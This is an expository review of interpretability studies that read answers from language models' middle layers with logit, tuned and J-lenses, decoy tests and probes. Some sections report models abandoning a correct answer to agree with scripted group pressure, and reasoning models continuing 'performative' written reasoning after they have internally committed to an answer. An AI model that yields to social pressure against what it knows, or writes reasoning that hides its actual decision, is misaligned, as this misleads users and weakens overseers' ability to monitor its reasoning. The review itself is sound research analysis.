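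Ruscio and Thompson repeated the test with three readers. The first was the logit lens, and the second was a form of tuned lens, fitted by linear regression to predict the model's final state. The third was a classifier trained on 1,500 other questions to pick the right token from among decoys. As a control, they trained an identical classifier on random labels, so that any candidate could count as "right". The table gives the range across the eight models.

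| Reader | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained classifier | 27–31% |
| Classifier trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three readers agree | 10–16% |

The random-label classifier performs about as well as guessing among nine candidates, which is right 11 percent of the time. If the same chance rate applies to the logit lens, correcting for lucky guesses lowers an observed share of 23 percent to about 14 percent, and 42 percent to about 35 percent. Five newer Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave similar shares under all three readers.

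The readers agree more often than chance would predict. In Llama-3.1-8B, they individually find the answer in 36, 42.5 and 30 percent of failures. If they were independent, all three would find it in fewer than 5 percent, but they do so in 13 percent. Unrelated errors in the three readers are therefore unlikely to explain the readable answers, although the readers could share a bias toward certain answers.

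### What beating a decoy can show

When right answers outscore decoys over many questions, the scores contain information about which answer is right, unless right answers have some general advantage over decoys. For example, if a layer had merely detected a question about cities, the scores of all nine candidate cities would rise, so this can't explain why the right birthplace outscores the other eight. Nor can the researcher's search through many layers explain it.

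A reader can pass the test on some questions just by favoring popular answers. If a dataset asks for people's nationalities and 30 percent of the answers are the same country, a reader that always gives that country the highest score will pass on 30 percent of the questions without using them. The random-label control doesn't rule this out, because a classifier trained on random labels can't learn which answers are popular. Ruscio and Thompson describe this control as one on the training labels and distinguish it from a test that shuffles labels across facts. A stricter check would shuffle the states between questions of the same kind, as Li and colleagues did in their multiple-choice test.

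A decoy test also ignores most of the answers the model could give. Suppose the right birthplace is *Boston*, the model answers *Chicago*, and *Chicago* is not among the eight decoys. If a middle layer gives *Chicago* a probability of .20, *Boston* .02 and every decoy less than .01, *Boston* counts as readable, even though the layer already favors the wrong answer by ten to one. To claim that the model had the right answer and later lost it, a researcher would need to include the model's own wrong answer among the decoys.

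A failed comparison is hard to interpret because the layer may contain no information about the answer, the lens may decode that information incorrectly, or one decoy may be unusually common. Even a clear success doesn't show that later layers use the answer.

### Readable answers and corrected answers

Ruscio and Thompson changed the final state to see what it lacked when the model failed. Each token has a direction in the output matrix, and its final score depends on how far the state extends along that direction. Moving the state along the right answer's direction to the median level for questions the model got right made the right first token rank first in 83 to 92 percent of failures in the eight main models. A random change of the same size did so in less than 1 percent. Adjusting only the winning wrong token to the typical level of a competitor on successful questions did so in 3 to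 8 percent.

These results are weak evidence of what the model knew, because the researchers chose the direction by looking up the right answer. The same kind of edit, aimed at a decoy, might rank the decoy first just as often, and comparing against a random direction doesn't test for that. Most answers also stayed wrong after the first token was recovered. With the edit, the models produced a fully correct answer on 30 to 38 percent of the failures.

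Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure whose correct answer was readable under the logit lens with an unreadable one that had lost by a similar margin at the output. This edit recovered the readable answers less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. If readable answers were close to being output, they should have been easier to recover, so a high score in the middle of the network is a poor guide to how close the model came to giving the right answer.

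Another experiment didn't require knowing the answer's direction. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the state entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failed one. This produced the right first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with at most 12 percent when the state came from a successful run on a different question. The state at that depth therefore carries support for the particular fact, which the later layers can turn into an answer. But the copied state came from a successful run, so the experiment doesn't show that the failed run contained the same support.

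They came closer to testing whether later layers use the answer by removing the answer's direction at the layer where it was strongest under the logit lens. In 60 readable failures per model, the answer's final score fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits relative to the winning token's, compared with less than 0.1 for a random direction. They treat the results for the eight main models as provisional because their code matched records by question text and some questions appear twice. A simpler explanation for the drop is that whatever lies along the answer's direction at a middle layer can pass straight through to the output, so removing it would lower the final score even if no later layer used it.

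### Normalizing the final state twice

An earlier version of the study contained an error that anyone applying a lens could make. Common software returns the last layer's state after the final normalization, and the original code normalized it again before applying the output matrix. These models use a form of normalization that divides the state by its typical size, $\mathrm{rms}(h)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $g$. Doing this twice gives

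$$\mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{norm}(h))=\frac{g\odot g\odot h}{\mathrm{rms}(g\odot h)}$$

The second pass squares the learned weights, so entries with large weights count for too much. This changes the order of the tokens as well as the scale of their scores.

Ruscio and Thompson compared the results with the models' real outputs on 50 questions per model. The top token matched in 16 to 88 percent of cases with double normalization, depending on the model, and in 96 to 100 percent with the corrected code. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest match rate, 16 percent, even though its distorted scores had a correlation of .956 with the real ones. A correlation over the whole vocabulary can be high even when the top token is wrong, because it hardly depends on the few highest-scoring tokens.

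The error affected one of the main conclusions. The earlier version reported that raising the answer's score almost never changed the top token in Qwen2.5-3B, and it divided models into those that lacked support for the right answer and those that gave a wrong answer too much. In the corrected version, the same edit works on 91 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, in line with the other models. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the division, though they note that the prompts and the set of failures also changed, so the error may not explain the whole difference. They replaced it with a formula that calculates, for each question, whether the wrong token will still lead after the edit. In every case where the formula predicted that it would, the edit failed to correct the answer.

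### An unstated country in the top 100

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) combined a decoy with a rank cut-off to test whether a language model that drops a right answer under group pressure still represents the reasoning behind it. Ni and Zou first tried to read the letter of the model's original choice in multiple-choice questions. As a check, they told the model which letter to report regardless of its own choice. The readout ranked the original letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so the letter's absence couldn't show that the model had changed its preference.

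Ni and Zou switched to statements with an unstated middle step, such as one completed by naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The model first completes the statement alone. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, such as *Rome*, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions *Spain*, which Ni and Zou call the *bridge*. They searched for the bridge at the position where the second answer begins, on the prompts where the model had changed from the right answer to the group's.

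The score is the bridge's hit@100 minus that of a decoy, which is the bridge from another fact of the same category and appears nowhere in the conversation. The score is averaged over a band of layers instead of taken from the best one, so searching more layers doesn't create more chances of a hit. In three of the four models, the J-lens scored .85, .22 and .24, while the logit lens scored .06, .00 and .05.

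The choice of layers favored the J-lens in one of these three. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou chose layers where the J-lens had beaten the logit lens by at least .25 on a separate set of questions. Only one layer, near the output, qualified under the rule they had used for the first model, and the J-lens's lead there was .06, which was within the margin of error. The comparison for Gemma-4-E4B is fairer, because Ni and Zou selected its layers without reference to the logit lens. They had predicted no difference between the lenses for that model, but found .24 against .05.

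### Moving the cut-off

Ni and Zou originally planned to use the top 10 as the cut-off. No layer of the first model, Qwen3.5-4B, qualified on practice questions, so they changed the cut-off to the top 100 before running any final tests and kept it for all four models. The 100th place has no special meaning, but fixing the cut-off in advance kept them from choosing one to suit the final results, much as Moffat's conference chairs fix their scoring before they see the outcomes.

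The table shows how the results for the switched answers depend on that choice. The last column uses no cut-off and gives the typical ratio between the decoy's rank and the bridge's rank under the J-lens.

| Model | J-lens, top 10 | J-lens, top 100 | J-lens, top 500 | Logit lens, top 100 | Decoy's rank ÷ bridge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .12 | .85 | .70 | .06 | 25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .00 | .22 | .41 | .00 | 3 |
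| Gemma-4-E4B | .00 | .24 | .56 | .05 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .00 | .03 | .21 | .00 | 3.5 |

The study would have found almost nothing outside the first model with the original cut-off of 10, but it would have found the bridge in all four models, including Llama, with a cut-off of 500. Qwen3.5-4B's score drops when the cut-off rises from 100 to 500, even though the bridge's own hit rate can't fall as the list gets longer. The decoy must have entered the top 500 in at least 15 percent of cases, which shows why a high cut-off needs a decoy.

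The evidence that the J-lens outperforms the logit lens is weaker than the evidence that the bridge is present. Without a cut-off, the J-lens's advantage remains in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, disappears in Qwen3.6-27B, and reverses slightly in Gemma, where the logit lens separates the bridge from the decoy better by a factor of about 1.2. For example, suppose the J-lens ranks the bridge 80th and the decoy 800th, while the logit lens ranks them 200th and 2,400th. Only the J-lens ranks the bridge within a cut-off of 100, but the logit lens separates the two answers more, with the decoy's rank 12 times the bridge's rather than 10 times.

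Which comparison matters depends on how the lens is used. Someone who reads the top 100 tokens by eye will see the bridge only with the J-lens. Someone checking whether a candidate they already have in mind ranks above a decoy at that layer would do about as well with either lens in Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B.

A smaller study shows the same sensitivity to the cut-off. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collova (2026) looked for prompts where the model Minerva-7B represented the right answer but didn't say it, using a rank cut-off of 10. They found 25 with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens, between 61 and 94 percent of the way through the network. On the four prompts found only with the J-lens, the answer ranked 8th or 9th under that lens and 17th to 21st under the logit lens, so a cut-off of 21 would have included all four under both.

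### What a readable bridge means

Ni and Zou also checked whether the models were copying the bridge from their own earlier answers, since *Madrid* in the conversation suggests *Spain*. When they hid those answers and repeated the test, the J-lens scores were .43, .29, .37 and .25 in the four models, so the models could compute the bridge from the question while giving the group's answer. Llama's score rose from .03 in the main test to .25, so its low score there could have been misleading.

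The bridge behind the wrong answer was readable too, scoring .40 under the J-lens when Qwen3.5-4B switched to the group's answer. A readable bridge therefore doesn't show which answer the model will give, because bridges for two conflicting answers can both outscore a decoy on average.

To test whether the right bridge could still influence the answer, Ni and Zou added its J-lens direction to the state at one layer. In Qwen3.5-4B this made the original answer the most likely next token in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a decoy bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19 and 9 percent. They chose the strength of the added direction after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat high. In Gemma the right bridge did no better than the decoy, although it had been about as readable as in Qwen3.6-27B. The added direction may not match the way Gemma uses the bridge,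 or Gemma may not have been using the bridge at that point.

Reading a model's favored answer from its middle layers was also no more accurate than asking for it. Ni and Zou had three copies of each model debate freely, and counted the candidate answer with the best average J-lens rank as each copy's hidden vote. In the first round after the copies had seen each other's answers, the hidden votes were right less often than the stated ones in all four models. In Qwen3.6-27B, for example, 70 percent of the hidden votes were right, compared with 78 percent of the stated ones.

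### How researchers score the J-lens

In the paper that introduced the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues used a range of cut-offs instead of a single one. They wrote six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word, such as *Mars* in a question about the color of the fourth planet, and looked for that word at one position in each prompt. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of these words that reach the top $k$ at any layer. They plotted it against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

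This area is closely related to the geometric mean rank. If the word's best rank over all layers is $r$ and the largest cut-off is $K$, the word contributes about

$$1-\frac{\ln r}{\ln K}$$

or zero if $r$ is greater than $K$. With $K=1{,}000$, a best rank of 10 contributes .67 and a best rank of 100 contributes .33. The measure therefore doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off, but it still depends on $K$ and on the decision to treat each tenfold improvement in rank as equally valuable.

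The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, including the two-step factual questions, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last. But when Gurnee and colleagues measured KL divergence from the final output instead, the tuned lens was closest to the output at every depth, and the J-lens was farther from it than the logit lens through most of the network. They consider the J-lens's distance from the output a strength, since they want the lens to show intermediate steps that the output leaves out.

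A hit at any layer counts, so the measure takes a maximum over layers, and it has no decoys to offset the resulting inflation. For a word with a random rank among 50,000 tokens, the expected score with $K=1{,}000$ is about .003 at one layer and .06 for the best of 25 independent layers. This inflation is small, but it would be larger for words that rank high on most prompts. Comparing the lenses removes only the inflation they share, and a lens whose readouts vary more from layer to layer has more nearly independent chances to score by luck.

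Taking the best layer also hides differences in when the lenses find a word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at the request of Anthropic, the J-lens's developer, notes that the intermediate words are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. If so, a lens that finds *Mars* twenty layers earlier scores no better for it. The reviewer also expects the J-lens to give some false positives and points out that picking the top $k$ tokens favors tokens whose scores vary most.

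*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) introduces the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that changes the gradient calculation to limit the build-up of errors. The paper measures pass@10 averaged over layers, which rewards early success. Suppose one lens finds a word at layers 5 to 24 of a 30-layer model and another finds it only at layers 20 to 24. Both get a perfect score if success at any layer is enough, but their averages are .67 and .17. The R-lens beat the J-lens on this average in all but the smallest models tested. Much of that advantage could disappear under an any-layer score, since the J-lens usually finds the same words later.

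Gurnee and colleagues' interventions don't depend on a rank cut-off for the readout. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Replacing one intermediate word with another also changed the final answer to the matching one more often with the J-lens's directions. These results are better evidence for the J-lens than the pass@k scores, because a lens can't do well on the interventions by ranking common words high.

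*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* shows how a lens can score well on rank while ignoring the prompt. Its beginner author measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token, and the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly, so this result doesn't contradict theirs on intermediate words. The author then set all but the largest 1 percent of the J-lens's weights to zero, and the damaged lens did better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. Yet across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Decoys as common as the right tokens would have exposed the problem, because a lens that ignores the prompt would rank both about equally.

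### Comparing right and wrong answers in pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build decoys into their definition of knowledge. For a given question, they take a set of right answers $A$, including paraphrases, and a set of plausible wrong answers $W$. A model's knowledge, under a scoring method $S$, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

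$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1\bigl[S(a)>S(w)\bigr]$$

Guessing gives a $K$ of one half if there are no ties. Knowledge is perfect when $K=1$, which means that every right answer outscores every wrong one. With a single right answer at rank $r$ among $n$ wrong ones, $K$ equals $1-(r-1)/n$. Averaging $K$ is then equivalent to averaging ranks divided by $n$, and knowledge is perfect when the right answer ranks first. Ruscio and Thompson's readability test therefore checks for perfect knowledge with one right token and up to eight wrong ones.

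Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge *hidden* if a score based on the model's internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product. To get difficult decoys, they sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model being tested and had another language model mark them as right or wrong. If the right answer from the dataset wasn't in the sample, they added it.

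They tried three output scores. Two were based on the probability of the answer's text, and the third was the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear classifier that reads the model's state after the question and a proposed answer. They chose the classifier's layer on separate questions, so its results aren't inflated by picking the layer that does best on the test itself.

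The internal score gave a higher $K$ than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative advantage averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Part of the advantage could come from training, since the internal score uses a classifier trained on questions with known answers, while the output scores involve no such training.

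One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave *BMW* a probability of .76 and *Volvo Buses* almost zero, and ranking the answers by probability gave a $K$ of 3/8. Ranking them by the "True" score gave 5/8. *Volvo Buses* and *BMW Group* tied at .98 on that score, and this definition of $K$ counts a tie as a loss. The classifier ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a $K$ of 1, although it gave *Volvo* only .080 and *BMW Group* .065.

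For about 7 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1 percent. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as knowing an answer perfectly without being able to generate it. But the classifier uses a state that the model computes after seeing the proposed answer, so it measures whether the model can recognize the answer. A lens applied before the reply begins measures something different, so an answer could pass one test and fail the other.

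The right answer may also have had an advantage because, in these cases, it came from the dataset while all its competitors came from the model. The classifier had learned from right answers that the model gave as its first choice and wrong ones sampled at high randomness, so it may have learned to favor cleanly worded names. Adding wrong names from the dataset as decoys would test this.

A selection experiment partly avoids the problem because all the candidate answers came from the model. The sampled answer with the highest classifier score was correct on 23.7 percent of questions, compared with 22.3 percent for the most probable sampled answer and 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary reply. When Gekhman and colleagues added the dataset's answer to the candidates, the classifier's top-scoring answer was correct on 32.0 percent of questions.

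## Experiments in which a correct early answer is lost

A statistic computed for the correct answer can differ from the same statistic computed for the model's final answer only when the model is wrong. Researchers have therefore built tasks on which models fail predictably. On several of these tasks, the correct answer seems to lead at a middle layer before a wrong answer overtakes it.

### False demonstrations

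In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used false examples to mislead 11 models on 14 datasets. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved classification problems, such as film reviews labeled positive or negative, and then a new one to solve. In the misleading version, the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so that every positive review was labeled *negative*. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, which has 28 layers, chose the falsely demonstrated label about twice as often after 40 examples as it did at first, so it was copying the error and not just guessing.

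Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and scored the predictions by "calibrated accuracy". Models often favor one label whatever the input, and small changes to the prompt can shift that preference. With two labels, a prediction therefore counts as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. Suppose a layer gives *True* a probability of .60 on pairs of sentences that match and .55 on pairs that don't. Its plain accuracy is 50 percent, because *True* is always the more probable label, but its calibrated accuracy is 100 percent.

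This measure removes any constant preference for a label, whether it comes from the model or the lens. But it needs the probabilities from the whole dataset, so it doesn't show what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Without the correction, GPT-J's early layers gave noisier results that were sometimes no better than the baseline, though a middle layer still beat the final output on most datasets.

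In GPT-J, true and false examples led to similar accuracy up to layer 13. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies separated between layers 13 and 14. Accuracy then kept improving with true examples and fell with false ones. The table shows the average calibrated accuracy with false examples, in percent, when Halawi and colleagues removed parts of the later layers (those after layer 16 in GPT-J).

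| Model | Full model | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward networks | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain in GPT-J is clear, but the one in GPT-NeoX could be noise. In GPT-J, late attention causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy. But the early answers that GPT-J loses were not very reliable, since guessing would score in the mid to high 30s on this mix of datasets and the same 16 layers reach 64.0 percent with true examples.

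Halawi and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to five attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. They selected the heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 percent on the 14 real datasets, and lowered accuracy with true examples by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. This is stronger evidence than the layer curves because it identifies components that add the wrong answer in late layers.

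The labels' ordinary meaning also mattered. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels *Positive* and *Negative* with A and B in one set of film reviews, the middle layers no longer beat chance. The early advantage may come from the model's association between favorable reviews and the word *positive*, which the examples later override.

### What the four statistics would show

An invented run with three tokens shows what values the statistics would take in such a case. The false examples lead the model to give the wrong label.

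| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | .25 | .60 | .40 | .20 |
| Wrong label | .30 | .30 | .50 | .75 |
| Another token | .45 | .10 | .10 | .05 |
| KL from final output (bits) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.54 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| Rank of the final choice | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the right label | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Log probability of the right label | −2.00 | −0.74 | −1.32 | −2.32 |

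KL divergence falls at every step because it is measured against the final output, even though that output is wrong. The rank of the final choice also improves. Entropy hardly changes between the middle and late layers, although the two labels swap order. Only the last two rows show that the correct label was ahead and then fell behind.

Liu and colleagues gave their classifier the output token's log loss at each layer, along with its rank. The log loss would also show growing support for the wrong label.

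Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured how much results on factual questions depend on whether the target is the model's own answer or the true answer. Four models answered questions with recurring answers, such as the country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, Rana averaged the states of all the questions to which a model gave the same answer, then checked which average was nearest to the state for a new question. Near the end of the network, this method identified the model's own answer on 86 to 94 percent of questions. With averages built from the true answers, it identified the true answer on only 61 to 75 percent. Readers could easily misread a curve for the model's own answer as evidence that the model knows almost everything it was asked.

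### Counting letters and words

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" on most prompts, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

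A linear classifier could recover how many times a letter occurs in a word from the state at the word's last token, with accuracy above 80 percent in most layers. At the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count but suppress it in their last layers.

They measured suppression with the *probability gap*, the probability of the answer the model gave minus that of the right count, averaged over about 100 failures per model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward network in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points to the gap. In the last layer, attention added 9 points and the feed-forward network added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network.

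These numbers don't establish that the right count was ever ahead. Both probabilities are usually tiny in early layers, so the gap starts near zero. It has to end above zero because Datta and colleagues included only prompts where the model's final answer was wrong. The gap can also widen while the right count gains probability. If the wrong count goes from .20 to .60 and the right one from .10 to .30, the gap grows from .10 to .30, but the logit difference stays the same. Plotting the right count's own rank and log probability would separate these cases. KL from the final output would fall as the wrong count became more probable, and in Qwen entropy would probably fall too, as probability concentrated on "1".

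A patching experiment gives some independent support for suppression. Datta and colleagues paired prompts with different counts and copied the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from one run into the other. This moved the model away from the first prompt's count by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two runs. They used only pairs in which the model had favored the right count on the first prompt, so the experiment doesn't directly explain the failures.

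The classifier results are also open to doubt. Datta and colleagues chose not to train a control classifier on random labels, because no word or token in the test set had appeared in training and the classifier couldn't have memorized its count. But longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a classifier that could read only a word's length would also beat chance. And if the state encodes the word's spelling, the classifier may be computing the count itself.

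*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a clearer reversal. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when asked how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Among the numbers from 1 to 19, the logit lens ranked 14 first at layers 22 and 23, the correct 10 first at layers 24 and 25, and 14 first again from layer 26. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 10 stayed among the top five through the last layers, but the wrong answer, 8, ranked above it. In the larger model, KL divergence from the final output would probably rise for two layers, which could be mistaken for noise, and entropy wouldn't show which number ranked first.

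This reversal comes from a single prompt. Venkatesh ran it with ten random seeds, but the model always chose its top token, so all ten runs gave the same result. The leading number also jumped from 14 to 4 to 17 between layers 11 and 13, so the correct number's brief lead could be luck. Venkatesh's stronger claim is that a linear reader can recover the count almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. But each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so the reader may be measuring prompt length.

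### How choosing failures creates lost answers

Studying only a model's failures can make it seem to lose correct answers even when its earlier layers are no more accurate than its output. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 two-option questions right, and the readout at layer 16 also gets 600 right, with errors independent of the model's. Layer 16 is then right on 240 of the 400 questions the model gets wrong, so someone who studied only those 400 would report that the model had the right answer and lost it 60 percent of the time. But layer 16 is also wrong on 240 of the 600 questions the model gets right, so the later layers gain as many right answers as they lose.

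Halawi and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure accuracy on every prompt, including those the model gets right. Searching all the layers for the best one adds more hits by chance. Decoys can correct for these, as in the tests of readable failures in *On the Tip of the Tongue* and the tests of models that yield to a group.

Luck can't explain every result of this kind. On a task with about 50 candidate answers, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on final-layer states from trials the model got wrong. The classifier recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The right answer was still decodable at the last layer, even though the model's output matrix favored another. However, a regular pattern of errors could help such a classifier. For instance, if a model usually gave the item listed just before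 the right one, the classifier could find the right answer using only the information about which wrong answer the model was going to give.

According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of the "hidden knowledge" that classifiers find in a model's internal states is due to biases in the output, and it becomes visible there once those biases are corrected. After this correction, internal states added only .008 to .076 to the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

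Rana's results on wrong answers support the same conclusion. Rana called a wrong answer a *near miss* if the model picked the right option in at least three of four orderings when the same question was multiple choice. The right answer's rank at a middle layer separated near misses from other errors with an AUC of .75 to .82. Its rank in the final output separated them about as well (.77 to .82), so in these cases the later layers had not erased the right answer. The model's confidence in its reply separated them much less well (.49 to .66).

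Rana also tested whether correcting a wrong answer proves that the model already had the right one. Late in the network, moving the state from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one corrected 83 to 97 percent of errors. Moving it toward a third answer, chosen at random, produced that answer in 82 to 95 percent of cases. An edit toward the right answer can therefore succeed even if the state did not favor that answer beforehand.

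### Answers decoded during written reasoning

Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so researchers can also look for the answer at successive points in that text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning Theater* that on easy questions the answer can be decoded long before the text reveals it. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

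At each point in the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final letter, whether or not it was correct, in three ways. They trained a classifier on the states at all positions so far, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and had another language model judge from the text which answer it was heading toward. On MMLU, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the second model's judgments were. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing after it has become confident of its answer.

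Averaged over positions in the text, the classifier predicted DeepSeek-R1's final letter on MMLU with 88 percent accuracy. A version trained on random labels reached 28 percent, and a linear classifier that saw only one position reached 32 percent. Each figure comes from that method's best layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the difference. The classifier may still work out some answers itself from the model's representation of the question. The random-label version can't rule this out, because no classifier could learn to predict random labels on new questions.

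The forced answers fill part of that gap because they come from the model itself. They show that the model could give its final answer early, though asking for the answer may prompt a computation the model had not yet done. Part of the lead over the text reader also arises because Boppana and colleagues told the reader to reply "N/A" instead of guessing too early.

An early answer may also be wrong. On a question about Python 3, the classifier's confidence in an option that fits Python 2 rose to 90 percent. That confidence changed when the text reached the difference between the two versions, and the model corrected itself. An 88 percent match with the model's own final answers is therefore weak evidence of how often the model knows the right answer.

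*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compares internal and written answers, across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. The model's internal commitment to an answer coincided with the answer's appearance in the text on an average of 61.9 percent of steps.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, suggest another reason an answer can be decoded, which is that the model is about to mention it as one of several options it is comparing. Just before the model writes an option's name, its state must contain the information needed to write it. A researcher who decodes the correct option partway through and then sees a different final answer may wrongly conclude that the model lost the correct answer. Logit lens results are especially easy to misread this way because the logit lens decodes the next token.

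One experiment tested the idea on synthetic puzzles, using responses that ended in the right answer. It trained two readers of the same kind, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. Both made their predictions at the point just before the text first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one.

| Model | Next mention | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
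|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 | .234 | .221 | .186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 | .244 | .240 | .192 |

Han and colleagues added a tenth of the right candidate's vector to each of Qwen's states to check that the second reader could have found the final answer. This raised accuracy from .221 to .317, so the reader was sensitive to an answer in that form, though the model could encode its answer differently. In an exploratory test, they replaced the state with one from just before a different candidate was mentioned. The next candidate mentioned changed to match in 70 percent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent.

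A follow-up on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and multiple-choice questions seemed to give a similar result, with accuracy of .794 for the next option and .303 for the final letter. But one control failed. When Han and colleagues shuffled the labels for the next option, accuracy should have dropped to about one third, but it was .426. Models tend to discuss options in order, so a reader can partly guess which comes next. Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from this experiment and do not count it as a replication.

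With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the order reversed. At one layer, the final-answer reader beat its baseline by .628 and the next-mention reader beat its own by .230. The model, task, positions and type of reader had all changed, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some readers did not train properly. Han and colleagues therefore decline to generalize from either result, and say theirs does not contradict Boppana and colleagues' measurements. On the 102 questions Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the final-answer reader picked the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent. The reader was trained to predict the model's answer, so these figures can't show whether the correct answer was also present.

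## Entropy and confidence tested by stopping early

A readout that gives a wrong token nearly all the probability has very low entropy, because entropy is the log loss the readout would have if its own probabilities were true. Testing whether a confident layer is correct requires comparing its top token with the right answer. Engineers have often made this comparison while working on *early exit*, which saves computation by stopping a network at an intermediate layer once some measure of confidence passes a cut-off, and outputting that layer's top choice. If stopping early barely lowers accuracy, the layers at which inputs stopped were about as accurate on those inputs as the last layer would have been.

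### Stopping when entropy is low

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added small classifiers, called branches, partway through image-recognition networks. Each branch gives a probability to every label, and the network calculates the entropy of those probabilities. If the entropy is below the branch's cut-off, the network outputs the most probable label and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next branch. If it reaches the last layer, that layer gives an answer whatever the entropy.

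They tested two networks on photographs in ten categories. In a version of AlexNet with cut-offs of .0001 and .05, 66 percent of the images stopped at the first branch and 25 percent at the second. Accuracy was 79.2 percent, up from 78.4 for the original network. This small gain may not come from stopping early, because they also retrained the network together with its branches. In a version of ResNet with cut-offs of .3 and .2, 42 percent of the images stopped at the first branch, and accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 percent.

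With natural logarithms, an entropy below .0001 requires a top probability above .99999, while an entropy below .3 requires only about .91. The two networks sorted the same photographs with similar accuracy, so an entropy that indicates a reliable answer in one network may not indicate one in another.

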